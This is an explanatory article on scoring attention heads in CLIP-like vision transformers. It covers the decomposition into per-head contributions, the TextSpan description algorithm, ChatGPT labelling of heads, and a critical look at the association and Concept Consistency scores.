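# Scoring attention heads in CLIP-like models for consistency and specialisation

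## What does a single attention head contribute to CLIP's image representation?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that measures how well text fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021, and other groups, including the open-source project OpenCLIP, have since trained models of the same design on other data. The image half of these models typically contains a hundred or more small parallel units called attention heads. The vector CLIP computes for an image can be split algebraically into a sum with a separate term for every head. Since 2023 researchers have used this split to describe individual heads in ordinary phrases. In one large CLIP model, one head's descriptions include "A charcoal gray color" and "Image with a red color", and another's include "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Since 2024 researchers have also used the split to score heads by how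 well each head's descriptions agree with each other and how much different heads overlap.

### Two encoders and a shared space

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, described the original model. It has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. That length is 512 in the smaller models discussed here and 768 in the large one. OpenAI trained both encoders together on 400 million images with their accompanying text, collected from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of N image-text pairs, with N set at 32,768. There are N² ways to combine an image from the batch with a text from the batch, and only N of them are real pairs. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the N² −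 N false ones, hence the word "contrastive". The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\;\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

Here M_image(I) is the vector for image I, and M_text(t) is the vector for text t. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The bars stand for a vector's length.

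CLIP can sort images into categories without having been trained on a fixed list of them, which is called zero-shot classification. A user puts each class name into a template to make sentences such as "A photo of a dog", encodes them, and assigns the image to the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. The best of the original models reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. Researchers also usually use zero-shot accuracy to measure the damage when they switch off part of a CLIP model.

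### The vision transformer

Radford and colleagues trained image encoders of two designs. The head scores concern one of these, the vision transformer (ViT), which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced. A ViT first cuts the image into square patches. The models' names give the size of the network and the side of a patch in pixels, so ViT-B-32 is a "base" model with 32-pixel patches and ViT-L-14 is a "large" one with 14-pixel patches. At the usual resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, ViT-B-32 has 49 patches and ViT-L-14 has 256. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position.

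An additional token, the class token, does not correspond to any patch and starts from the same learned vector for every image. At the end of the network, the model produces the image representation from the class token alone, so information from the patches can affect the representation only if it reaches the class token within the network.

The tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the base models and 24 in the large one. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately. Information moves between tokens only in the attention blocks. Both kinds of block add their output to the existing vectors and do not overwrite them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If Z^l stands for all the tokens after layer l, and MSA for multi-head self-attention, then

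$$\hat{Z}^{l} = \text{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}) + Z^{l-1}, \qquad Z^{l} = \text{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l}) + \hat{Z}^{l}$$

An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel, 12 per layer in the base models and 16 in the large one. For the class token, each head computes an attention weight for every token, with the weights summing to 1, and multiplies every token's vector by a learned value-output matrix. The weighted sum of the results is the head's output, which is added to the class token. The weights differ from image to image, while the matrix stays the same.

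### From one vector to a sum over heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, took advantage of the fact that the blocks only ever add. The class token's final vector must equal its starting vector plus everything that the attention blocks and the MLPs have added to it. CLIP then multiplies this final vector by a matrix P, which maps it into the space shared with text. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, so P can act on every piece separately:

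$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P[Z^0]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\big[\text{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})\big]_{cls} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} P\big[\text{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)\big]_{cls}$$

The subscript *cls* picks out the class token, and L is the number of layers. This is the split by layers. The attention terms split further, because the output of an attention block is itself a sum over its H heads and over the tokens on which each head draws (the N patches, plus the class token as number 0):

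$$\big[\text{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})\big]_{cls} = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N} W_{VO}^{l,h}\,\big(\alpha_i^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}\big)$$

In this formula α is the attention weight from the class token to token i, W_VO is the head's value-output matrix, and z is token i as it stands when it enters the layer. Putting the second equation into the first gives one small vector for every combination of token, layer and head, and adding these up over the tokens gives the share of a whole head:

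$$c_{i,l,h} = P\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,\big(\alpha_i^{l,h}\, z_i^{l-1}\big), \qquad c_{\text{head}}^{l,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} c_{i,l,h}$$

ViT-L-14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 tokens, so a single image produces nearly 99,000 of the small vectors. Summing the vectors for one token over all layers and heads gives that patch's contribution to the image representation. Gandelsman and colleagues used these contributions to map which parts of an image match a given text.

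The equations leave out layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. It occurs in two places. The normalisation before each block doesn't affect the split, which concerns only the blocks' outputs, but the normalised token replaces z in the second equation. The normalisation just before P is harder to handle because it acts on the total. Gandelsman and colleagues run the model on the image, record the mean and standard deviation, and fold the resulting scale factor into P. They divide the constant vector that remains equally among the small vectors c, so the sum is still exact. Because the standard deviation comes from the total, the length of a head's share depends somewhat on what everything else in the network has added, but the scale factor is the same for all heads on a given image.

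### Comparing a head with a sentence

Every term in the sum has passed through P, so it lies in the space where CLIP compares images with text. Because the inner product distributes over sums, the inner product of a sentence's vector with the image vector equals the sum of its inner products with the separate terms. One head therefore adds ⟨M_text(t), c_head⟩ to the match between the image and the sentence t. If t is "A photo of a dog", some heads raise the dog score for a given picture and others lower it. These amounts, together with those from the MLPs and the starting vector, add up to the total score.

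This makes a comparison between heads and sentences well defined, but the comparison may not be informative. Training adjusted only the total, so a single head's output need not align with any phrase a person would write, and each head has to be checked separately. Gandelsman and colleagues search for suitable phrases with an algorithm called TextSpan.

The same decomposition applies to CLIP's other type of image encoder, a convolutional network called a ResNet, as well as to vision transformers. The ResNet ends in a single attention layer that pools the image into one vector, and *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) writes that vector as a sum over heads and tokens. The paper also notes that there are few heads compared with the number of concepts CLIP learns, so each head has to encode several, which makes whole heads harder to interpret.

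### Direct contributions, indirect effects and mean ablation

The vector c_head is the head's direct contribution, meaning what the head adds to the final representation without passing through later layers. A head usually also has an indirect effect, which is its influence on what later layers add. For example, the vector that a head in the fifth-to-last layer adds to the class token goes straight to the output, but it is also part of the input to the next four layers and may change what they add. The head also updates the patch tokens, and those updates can affect the final representation only through later layers. The sum above counts indirect effects in the direct contributions of the later components.

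Gandelsman and colleagues measure how much a component matters with mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a set of images. They then check how much zero-shot accuracy falls. The average keeps whatever the component adds to all images alike and removes the variation between images, which is the only part that can help tell a dog from a truck. To study a component's direct contribution, they make the replacement in the final sum and leave the input to all later layers unchanged.

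Indirect effects are harder to measure. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) found this with MLP neurons in OpenAI's ViT-B-32. When they replaced the activations of all the neurons in layer 9 with averages and let the rest of the network run on, ImageNet accuracy was 52.3%. When they ablated only the part of those neurons' output that later attention heads carry to the final vector, accuracy was 29.6%, even though this intervention was narrower. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later parts of a network often make up for some of the loss when a component fails, so the measured effect is too small. Direct contributions do not have this problem, which is a practical reason for working with them even though they leave out part of a head's influence.

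### Why the scores cover only the last four layers

In their 2023 paper Gandelsman and colleagues asked which terms of the sum matter for classification. They worked with three OpenCLIP models that had learned from LAION-2B, a public collection of images with captions, and took both the averages and the accuracies from ImageNet's validation set. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs at once had little effect:

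| Model | Accuracy before | MLP direct contributions averaged | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 |
| ViT-H-14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 |

In their 2024 paper, Gandelsman and colleagues also report that the direct contributions of the MLPs are nearly constant across images, which explains why an average can replace them so well. For the attention layers, they replaced the direct contributions of all layers up to a given depth with their averages, and gradually increased that depth. Accuracy hardly changed until the replacement reached the last four layers, then fell drastically. They concluded that the late attention layers build most of the image representation and confined the rest of their analysis to those four layers.

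The conclusion covers only direct contributions. Early layers and MLPs prepare the tokens that the late heads use, and the experiment leaves that preparation in place. ImageNet accuracy is also a narrow measure. Its categories are common nouns, so if a head mainly contributed information about, say, where a photo was taken, removing its whole contribution could change accuracy very little. Averaging the MLPs also causes nearly three times as large a loss in ViT-B-16 as in ViT-L-14, so the late heads explain the smaller model somewhat less completely.

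*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024) later applied the four-layer cut to six models, the OpenAI and OpenCLIP versions of ViT-B-32, ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-14. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) did the same for its own score. The original ablations did not include OpenAI's models or any ViT-B-32. The 2024 paper on neurons gives some support for extending the cut to them, since it places the largest direct effects in OpenAI's ViT-B-32 at attention layers 9 to 11, the last three when counting from 0.

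| Models | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Heads in the last four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, ViT-B-16 | 12 | 12 | 144 | 48 |
| ViT-L-14 | 24 | 16 | 384 | 64 |

The published scores fit these counts. The association score is the share of heads with at least three descriptions that match the head's label. The 2024 paper reports a score of 0.437 for OpenAI's ViT-B-32, which is 21 of 48 heads, and 0.453 for OpenAI's ViT-L-14, which is 29 of 64. One head therefore changes a base model's score by about two percentage points. These counts include a third of all the heads in a base model but only a sixth of those in the large one, which matters when comparing models of different sizes.

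### Two properties to score

Once each of these heads has a handful of descriptions and a one-word label, the association score and the 2025 paper's Concept Consistency Score both measure whether a head's descriptions all concern the same property. The 2024 paper's entanglement score instead measures whether each property belongs to one head or to many.

In the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14 that Gandelsman and colleagues described in 2023, consistency and specialisation do not always occur together. Head 11 in layer 22 has five descriptions that nearly all concern colour, such as "Sepia-toned photograph" and "High-contrast black and white". Heads 0 and 9 in layer 21 are just as consistent and are also about colour, so the three heads differ little from one another. Head 6 in layer 21 has unrelated descriptions, including Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race, urban street fashion and a countryside sunrise.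 Madasu and colleagues list a head with the same number and nearly the same descriptions under the label "Professions", but only "An image of a Animal Trainer" clearly fits that label. Even if no other head in the model had the label, it would describe very little of what this head does.

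## How are text descriptions attached to a head?

A head adds a different vector to the representation of each image, so a text description is matched to a direction along which those vectors vary, rather than to any one vector. If a head greatly raises the match with "Image with a red color" for some images and greatly lowers it for others, it carries information about redness. Gandelsman and colleagues built TextSpan on this idea. It takes a head's outputs on many images and picks, from a fixed pool of sentences, a few whose directions account for most of the variation.

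### What TextSpan tries to maximise

TextSpan works on one head at a time. The head's outputs on K images form the rows of a matrix C, which has 768 columns for ViT-L-14. CLIP's text encoder turns each of M candidate sentences into a vector, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix R. Before searching for descriptions, TextSpan projects the rows of R onto the space spanned by the head's outputs, which discards any part of a sentence's vector that the head could never produce. The user chooses m, the number of descriptions to return.

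The aim is to find the set of m sentences, T, that explains the most variance:

$$V_{\text{explained}}(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{T}}(c_k - c_{\text{avg}})\big\rVert_2^2, \qquad c_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k$$

Here c_k is the head's output on image k. Proj_T keeps only the part of a vector that a weighted sum of the chosen sentences' vectors can reproduce. Because the average is subtracted, whatever the head adds equally to all images does not count, as in mean ablation. The square removes the sign, so a sentence can enter the set because the head pushes some images strongly away from it. The result also depends on the images. If none of them contained writing, the chosen sentences would be unlikely to describe a head's ability to tell letters apart.

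Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, solves the same problem exactly when any direction is allowed. Its directions come without names, though, and restricting the choice to sentences takes away the exact solution. The pool that Gandelsman and colleagues used has 3,498 sentences, from which one can form more than four quadrillion sets of five. TextSpan therefore builds the set greedily, one sentence at a time:

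1. Compute the inner product of every sentence with every head output, D = RCᵀ. Row j of D shows how far the head moves each image towards or away from sentence j.
2. Compute the variance of each row across the images, and pick the sentence j* with the largest variance.
3. Remove the direction of that sentence from every head output:

$$C[k] \leftarrow C[k] - \frac{\langle C[k], R[j^*]\rangle}{\lVert R[j^*]\rVert^2}\,R[j^*]$$

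4. Remove the same direction from every sentence in R, by the same formula.
5. Return to step 1 until there are m sentences.

TextSpan also adds up the parts it removes from the outputs. The final sum is the head's output rebuilt from the chosen descriptions alone. Later rounds never change earlier picks, so the first five descriptions are the same whether the user asks for five or sixty.

### A worked example

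Suppose a head's outputs have only two coordinates, and on four images they are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The pool has three sentences: "red" with the vector (1, 0), "scarlet" with (0.8, 0.6) and "night" with (0, 1). The outputs average to zero, so the variance of a sentence's inner products with them is the mean of the squared inner products.

| Sentence | Inner products, round 1 | Variance | Vector after removing "red" | Inner products, round 2 | Variance |
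|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2, −2, 0, 0 | 2 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| scarlet | 1.6, −1.6, 0.6, −0.6 | 1.46 | (0, 0.6) | 0, 0, 0.6, −0.6 | 0.18 |
| night | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.5 |

TextSpan picks "red" in the first round. It then removes the direction of "red", which sets the first coordinate of every output and every sentence to zero. This removes most of the variance of "scarlet" but none of the variance of "night", so TextSpan picks "night" second. A cruder method that returned the top two sentences from the first round would give "red" and "scarlet", which mean nearly the same thing.

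TextSpan chooses "night" second only because "scarlet" lost length in the first round and the algorithm does not stretch the shortened sentence vectors back to their old length. If it did, "scarlet" would become (0, 1) and tie with "night". The objective does not separate them either, because "red" with "scarlet" spans the same plane as "red" with "night", and both pairs explain the whole variance of 2.5. The bias is sensible for a human reader, since what remains of "scarlet" is the part that has nothing to do with red, and "scarlet" would be a poor name for that.

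TextSpan thus tends to pass over near-synonyms, which makes five descriptions of one property harder to get than they look. After each removal, the head's output must still vary along a direction that another sentence about the same property fits best. This happens with head 10 in layer 22 of the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14, whose descriptions cover yellow, orange, cold green tones, pink and sepia. A head that responded only to a picture's brightness would be as specialised as a head can be, but its list would look mixed, because one sentence about brightness would account for most of its variation and the other four descriptions would have to come from the little that was left.

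The lists also don't show how much variance each description explains. In the example, "red" explains 80% of the variance and "night" 20%, but a reader who saw only the two words could not tell which mattered more.

### How many directions lie behind a list

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, show that TextSpan is a lightly modified form of simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit. This older greedy algorithm from signal processing approximates many signals at once with a few entries from a fixed dictionary. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) also connects TextSpan to this algorithm.

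Basile and colleagues also tested whether TextSpan in practice describes only a head's first principal component, the single direction along which its output varies most. They used the same OpenCLIP model and pool. For each head in the last four layers, they selected five sentences that approximate the first component alone and compared them with TextSpan's five. The two lists were extremely similar for head 8 in layer 22, whose descriptions all concern letters. Their agreement was almost five standard deviations above the average similarity between TextSpan's descriptions and the pool. For other heads, the lists differed substantially but still shared a broad theme.

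This qualifies the lesson of the worked example. A single dominant direction can produce five matching descriptions if no one sentence captures it fully, because each new sentence captures part of what the earlier ones missed. But in the late layers of the large vision transformers that Basile and colleagues measured, the first component accounts for only about 10% of a head's variance, and they conclude that some heads spread their role over several components. They also found that the outputs of late heads lie on curved surfaces, which a method based on sums of fixed directions can only approximate.

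### Where the sentences come from

TextSpan can return only descriptions that are already in its pool. Gandelsman and colleagues generated their pool with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Their prompt asked for short, general image characteristics, one at a time, over as many categories as possible, and gave six example phrases. Two of these, "Wildlife in their natural habitat" and "An image with cold green tones", later appeared among the top five descriptions of heads. The researchers then manually prompted ChatGPT for more sentences of kinds they had found in the initial result, such as colours and letters. The paper does not make clear whether this result was ChatGPT's first list or a first set of head descriptions. If it was a set of head descriptions, they fitted the pool partly to the heads it was meant to describe.

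The sentences vary in quality. "Vibrant vitality" and "Subtle nuance" don't describe anything one could check in a picture, and the top description of a head in layer 20 is the garbled "Intrica wood carvingte".

The make-up of the pool can favour some properties over others in two ways. First, TextSpan can fill all five places with a property that has hundreds of sentences, because they offer many distinct directions, but at most two places with a property that has only two. A head devoted to the second property will look mixed however specialised it is. Second, a property with many varied sentences is more likely to have one that lies near any leftover direction. This may partly explain why sentences that name a country, city or region appear in the top five of at least 12 of the 16 heads in layer 20 of the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14. Some of these heads have no other geographical theme. One of them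 has "Photo taken in Bangkok, Thailand" alongside descriptions of a grumpy facial expression and ceramic patterns.

Another possible explanation is that CLIP does devote many heads to places and colours, because captions on the internet often mention where a photo was taken and what colour things are. We cannot tell from the lists alone which explanation is right. Running TextSpan again with an equal number of sentences for each property would help. If the excess of places came from the pool, it should then shrink.

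*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025), which is related work on generative models, starts from a property instead of a head. It takes a list of words for a property, such as colours, measures what fraction of each head's variance those words can explain, and ranks the heads by that fraction. The fraction measures how strongly a head is tied to the property, which TextSpan's lists do not. But *Head Pursuit* runs into the same difficulty, and warns that incomplete or noisy word lists can bias the selection towards spurious or underrepresented concepts.

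### How much of the head the descriptions keep

Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether the chosen descriptions capture the variation that CLIP uses. For each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14, they replaced the head's direct contribution with its projection onto that head's own descriptions. They replaced all the other terms in the sum (the MLPs and the earlier attention layers) with averages. With 60 descriptions per head, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, against 75.25% for the original model. Some of the 2.48-point drop comes from averaging the MLPs, which slightly lowers accuracy on its own.

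The result is less impressive than it seems because a head's output varies in at most 64 dimensions, even though it has 768 entries. The 16 heads in a layer divide up tokens that are 1,024 entries long, so each head works in 64 dimensions before a linear map converts its result to 768 entries. Sixty distinct directions nearly fill a 64-dimensional space, whatever sentences they come from.

A comparison between pools is therefore better evidence. Gandelsman and colleagues ran the same test with two control pools of 3,498 entries each, one of the most common English words and one of random vectors that corresponded to no text. The ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than either control at all six sizes tested, from 10 to 60 descriptions per head. The sentences thus match the heads' variation better than arbitrary directions do. However, later work bases its labels and scores on the first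 five descriptions, and the test used at least 10, so it does not show how much of a head those five capture.

The researchers built a fourth pool by asking ChatGPT for 40 characteristics of each ImageNet class that fit almost all images of the class but don't name it. This gave 28,767 different sentences. With few descriptions per head, this pool reached higher accuracy than the general one, but with 60 per head the two were about equal. Part of the gain may come from having eight times as many candidates, and part from basing the sentences on the classes in the test. Even so, the general pool evidently lacks some sentences that would have described the heads more efficiently.

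### Clear and unclear heads

Gandelsman and colleagues published the first five descriptions for all 64 heads. They range from lists with an obvious theme to lists with none:

| Head | Descriptions, in the order TextSpan chose them | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 8 | Photos with the letters V, F, D, T and X | Letters |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Six subjects; four people; the numbers 3, 10 and fifteen | Counting |
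| Layer 22, head 1 | A semicircular arch; an isosceles triangle; an oval; a rectangular object; a sphere | Shapes |
| Layer 23, head 11 | Photos with the letters N and J; a serendipitous discovery; a fin; an unusual angle | Letters, in part |
| Layer 22, head 9 | Food; soap bubbles; a music performance; hands in an embrace; futuristic technology | None |
| Layer 20, head 7 | Energetic children; a grumpy face; ceramic patterns; Bangkok; subdued moments | None |

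The counting head shows how a list of descriptions can be informative as a whole. "Image with four people" on its own could point to a head for people. Together with "The number fifteen", it suggests that the head responds to quantity, whether the picture shows several objects or a written numeral.

To check that the descriptions fit the images, the researchers retrieved the images for which a head's output was most similar to its top description, and these matched. They repeated this with the top ten descriptions for three randomly chosen heads, and the images matched in most cases. They also mapped which parts of an image contribute to a description. In a picture of Paris, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed to the direction "Photo taken in Paris, France" in head 13 of layer 22. Because these checks use the images with the strongest response, they provide little evidence of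 what the head does on an ordinary image.

Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible reasons why some heads have no clear theme:

- **The head has no coherent property.** Nothing in CLIP's training forces each head to have a role that people would recognise.
- **The pool lacks the right sentences.** The head may track a property that none of the 3,498 sentences mentions, in which case TextSpan returns the nearest substitutes.
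- **Several heads work together.** A group of heads may have a coherent role only when one considers their outputs jointly, and TextSpan looks at each head by itself.

The paper does not test these explanations against each other, and they call for different remedies. A larger or more balanced pool would help only if suitable sentences are missing. If heads perform a role jointly, the algorithm would need to run on groups of heads. If a head has no coherent property, changing the sentences will not give it one. The worked example adds the possibility that a head is so narrow that one sentence fully describes it. Publishing the share of variance that each sentence explains would reveal such a head, because the first sentence's share would be far larger than the rest. Other methods derive descriptions from a head's weights, so they do not depend on a set of images, but they still require a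 list of candidate phrases.

### From five descriptions to one label

TextSpan returns a list of sentences for each head, but no label for what they have in common. Gandelsman and colleagues read the lists and wrote labels such as "Shapes" themselves, which is manageable for one model with 64 heads. In their 2024 paper, Madasu and colleagues wanted labels for six models, with a total of 320 heads in their last four layers. They labelled five heads by hand and put each head's descriptions and label in a ChatGPT prompt as examples. ChatGPT then labelled the remaining heads. This is called in-context learning, because the model learns the task from examples in its prompt without further training.

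Madasu and colleagues used the same procedure in 2025, with five descriptions per head and a label meant to capture their dominant concept. Each head gets one label, even if its descriptions have nothing in common. In such cases, ChatGPT often chose a word that only indicates variety. They list 11 heads in OpenAI's ViT-L-14 for which at most one description fits the label, and six of these are labelled "Diverse" or "Diversity". Other heads are labelled "Varied" or "Variety". Heads with these labels are effectively unlabelled, because the words don't name a property of images.

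Very broad labels cause the opposite problem. In OpenAI's ViT-B-32, eight heads have descriptions that all fit their labels, but two of those labels are "Descriptive" and "Descriptions". Nearly any sentence in a pool of image descriptions would fit those words, so agreement with them means much less than agreement with "Colors". When descriptions are scored against the label, how consistent a head appears therefore depends partly on how broad a word ChatGPT chose.

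The same descriptions can also receive different labels. Gandelsman and colleagues label a list of pointillism, basket weave, barcodes, houndstooth and quilted fabric "Textures". Their full results give this list for head 0 in layer 22, and Madasu and colleagues label the head with that number "Patterns". Both words are reasonable, but their lists also contain "Artistic", "Art", "Artwork" and "Artforms" as separate labels, as well as "Locations", "Settings" and "Environments". Any count of how many heads share a property depends on whether one treats such words as the same.

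## How is the consistency of a head's descriptions scored?

One way to score a head's consistency is to count how many of its descriptions fit its label. Madasu and colleagues have published two scores of this kind. They matched descriptions to labels by hand for the association score (2024) and used language models for the Concept Consistency Score (CCS, 2025). Both scores measure agreement between pieces of text, so the head's outputs affect them only through the descriptions that TextSpan picked.

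### Matching by hand

Madasu and colleagues compared each head's descriptions with the label that ChatGPT had given the head, and counted the heads for which at least three descriptions matched. The association score is the share of heads that pass this test:

$$\text{Association} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\big[m(h) \geq 3\big]$$

Here m(h) is the number of matching descriptions for head h, and H is the number of heads scored. The symbol 𝟙[·] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Madasu and colleagues don't report how many people did the matching, whether they worked separately, or how they settled doubtful cases.

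Because of the threshold, the score doesn't distinguish a head with three matching descriptions from one with five, or a head with two from one with none. The score also applies to a whole model, so it can't be used to rank heads.

### The Concept Consistency Score

CCS keeps the number of matches for each head. Madasu and colleagues take the five descriptions T₁ to T₅ that TextSpan returns for head h, and the label C_h that ChatGPT writes after reading them. The score is then

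$$\text{CCS}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb{1}\big[T_i \text{ aligns with } C_h\big]$$

Three language models act as judges: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google and Claude Sonnet from Anthropic. A description counts as a match only if all three accept it. Three of the published examples show how the count works:

| Label | Descriptions that match | Descriptions that don't | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
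| Animals | Prairie grouse; a donkey; a penguin; leopard print patterns; a reptile close-up | none | 5 |
| Locations | Monument Valley; Andorra; Fiji | Majestic animal; prairie grouse | 3 |
| Body parts | A leg | Colorful procession; monochrome portrait; graceful wings in motion; reading nook | 1 |

Even these showcase heads contain doubtful cases. Leopard print also appears on scarves, and a judge who rejected it would lower the "Animals" head's score to 4. Wings are body parts and a portrait normally shows a face, so a lenient judge could give the "Body parts" head a 3. Some examples also don't match the full lists of heads in the paper's appendix. The table of examples lists the "Animals" head as head 10 in layer 22, but the only head with that number in the appendix's list of top scorers is labelled "Colors". The "Locations" head with a score of 3 doesn't appear under its number in the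 list for that score either.

For a whole model, CCS@K is the share of heads with a score of exactly K:

$$\text{CCS@}K = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{CCS}(h) = K\big]$$

The published values again cover only the heads in the last four layers, so the CCS@5 of 0.167 for OpenAI's ViT-B-32 corresponds to 8 of 48 heads.

They then sort heads into bands. A score of 5 is high, 3 is moderate, and 0 or 1 is low. Scores of 2 and 4 have no band. Converting the published shares for the six models back into numbers of heads shows how many this leaves out:

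| CCS | Heads, all six models | Share | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 5% | Low |
| 1 | 21 | 7% | Low |
| 2 | 47 | 15% | none |
| 3 | 75 | 23% | Moderate |
| 4 | 83 | 26% | none |
| 5 | 79 | 25% | High |

The most common score is 4, and 130 of the 320 heads belong to no band. Leaving a gap between groups is reasonable for comparing clear cases, as Madasu and colleagues do when they switch off high and low heads to see which matter more for accuracy. But "high" then requires perfect agreement, so a single rejected description excludes a head from the band.

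### What the unanimity rule does

Madasu and colleagues adopted the unanimity rule to limit the influence of any one judge's biases. The rule also makes false matches rare. If each judge wrongly accepted one in ten unsuitable descriptions, and the judges' errors were independent, all three would accept only one in a thousand.

The rule also rejects good descriptions. Suppose each judge accepts a true match 95% of the time, again independently. All three then accept it with probability 0.95³, or 86%. A head whose five descriptions all fit its label scores 5 with probability 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. It scores 4 about 39% of the time, and 3 or lower about 15% of the time. With a single judge, the chance of a 5 would be 77%. If only two of the three judges had to accept each description, it would be 96%.

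Real judges are unlikely to be independent, because they were trained on overlapping text and would probably all have difficulty with the same odd sentences. If all three always erred on the same descriptions, the unanimity rule would have no effect and a perfect head would score 5 77% of the time, as with one judge. The true rate is presumably between 46% and 77%, if the 95% is about right. Most heads in the high band would then be fully consistent, but many other fully consistent heads would be among the 83 that score 4.

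The rule may not have affected the published scores at all. The first version of *Quantifying Interpretability in CLIP Models with Concept Consistency* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) used GPT-4o as the only judge. Adding two judges who can each veto a match can only lower a head's score or leave it unchanged. Yet all 36 CCS@K values, six for each of six models, are identical in the one-judge and three-judge versions.

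Those values imply that the judges accepted 1,067 of 1,600 descriptions. If Gemini and Claude had each independently rejected just 1% of the descriptions GPT-4o accepted, the total would have dropped by about 21. So either they accepted all of them and the extra judges changed nothing, or the table still contains GPT-4o's scores and doesn't follow the published rule.

### The check against a human reader

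To find out whether the judges' verdicts are reliable, Madasu and colleagues selected 100 descriptions from three of the models, together with their labels. One of the authors decided by hand whether each description fits its label, and they compared these decisions with the judges'. They report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two sides agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given each side's rate of yes answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three models have kappa values between 0.81 and 0.83, which is high by the usual standards.

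The judges accepted two-thirds of all descriptions. If the author did the same, chance agreement would be about 56%, and a kappa of 0.82 would mean that the author and the judges agreed on 92 descriptions out of 100. That is good agreement for single descriptions but less good for whole heads. If the 8% disagreement were spread evenly, about a third of heads would have at least one description on which they differ, and one is enough to move a head into or out of the high band.

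The first version had a similar check with 50 descriptions and GPT-4o alone, and kappa ranged from 0.68 to 0.76. The later figures are better, but some of them look inconsistent. Madasu and colleagues also report Spearman's and Kendall's correlation coefficients. When both sides give only yes or no answers, these two coefficients are equal (with the usual correction for ties), and kappa can't be larger than they are. This holds for the figures in the first version. In the later version, the figures for OpenAI's ViT-B-32 are a kappa of 0.821, a Spearman correlation of 0.737 and a Kendall correlation of 0.781. Either some of these numbers weren't calculated from yes-or-no verdicts on the same sentences, or some of them are wrong.

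The rater was an author of the paper and knew what the score was for. With only one rater, we also can't tell how often two people would agree, which is the natural standard for judging a machine. *Concept consistency score*, a summary from Howard's employer, the technology company Thoughtworks, calls the ratings "independent human evaluations", which overstates their independence.

A more important limitation is that the author who did the rating saw a sentence and a label, as the judges did. High agreement therefore means that the judges can tell whether "A leg" is a body part, but it is not evidence that the head responds to legs or that "Body parts" describes the head well.

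Human and machine matching also give very different association scores. The score's threshold of three matches corresponds to a CCS of 3 or more. Madasu and colleagues matched by hand in 2024 and found that 118 of the 320 heads (37%) passed. By CCS, 237 heads (74%) pass. For the OpenCLIP ViT-B-16, 8 of 48 heads pass by hand and 37 by CCS. The two papers describe the same labelling procedure and name the same six models, so their numbers should be similar. If anything, the CCS numbers should be lower, because CCS requires three judges to agree.

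ChatGPT may have written different labels the second time, or the human readers in 2024 may have been much stricter than the author who checked the judges in 2025. The published material doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, the share of heads counted as consistent can double without any change in the models.

### A label written to fit its own evidence

ChatGPT writes the label after reading the five descriptions, and the judges then check the label against those same descriptions. This makes agreement easier to reach than if the label came from elsewhere, because almost any list has at least one item that some label fits, and often a label fits two or three. For example, ChatGPT seems to have chosen the label "Body parts" because of a single description, "A leg", which then gives the head its only point.

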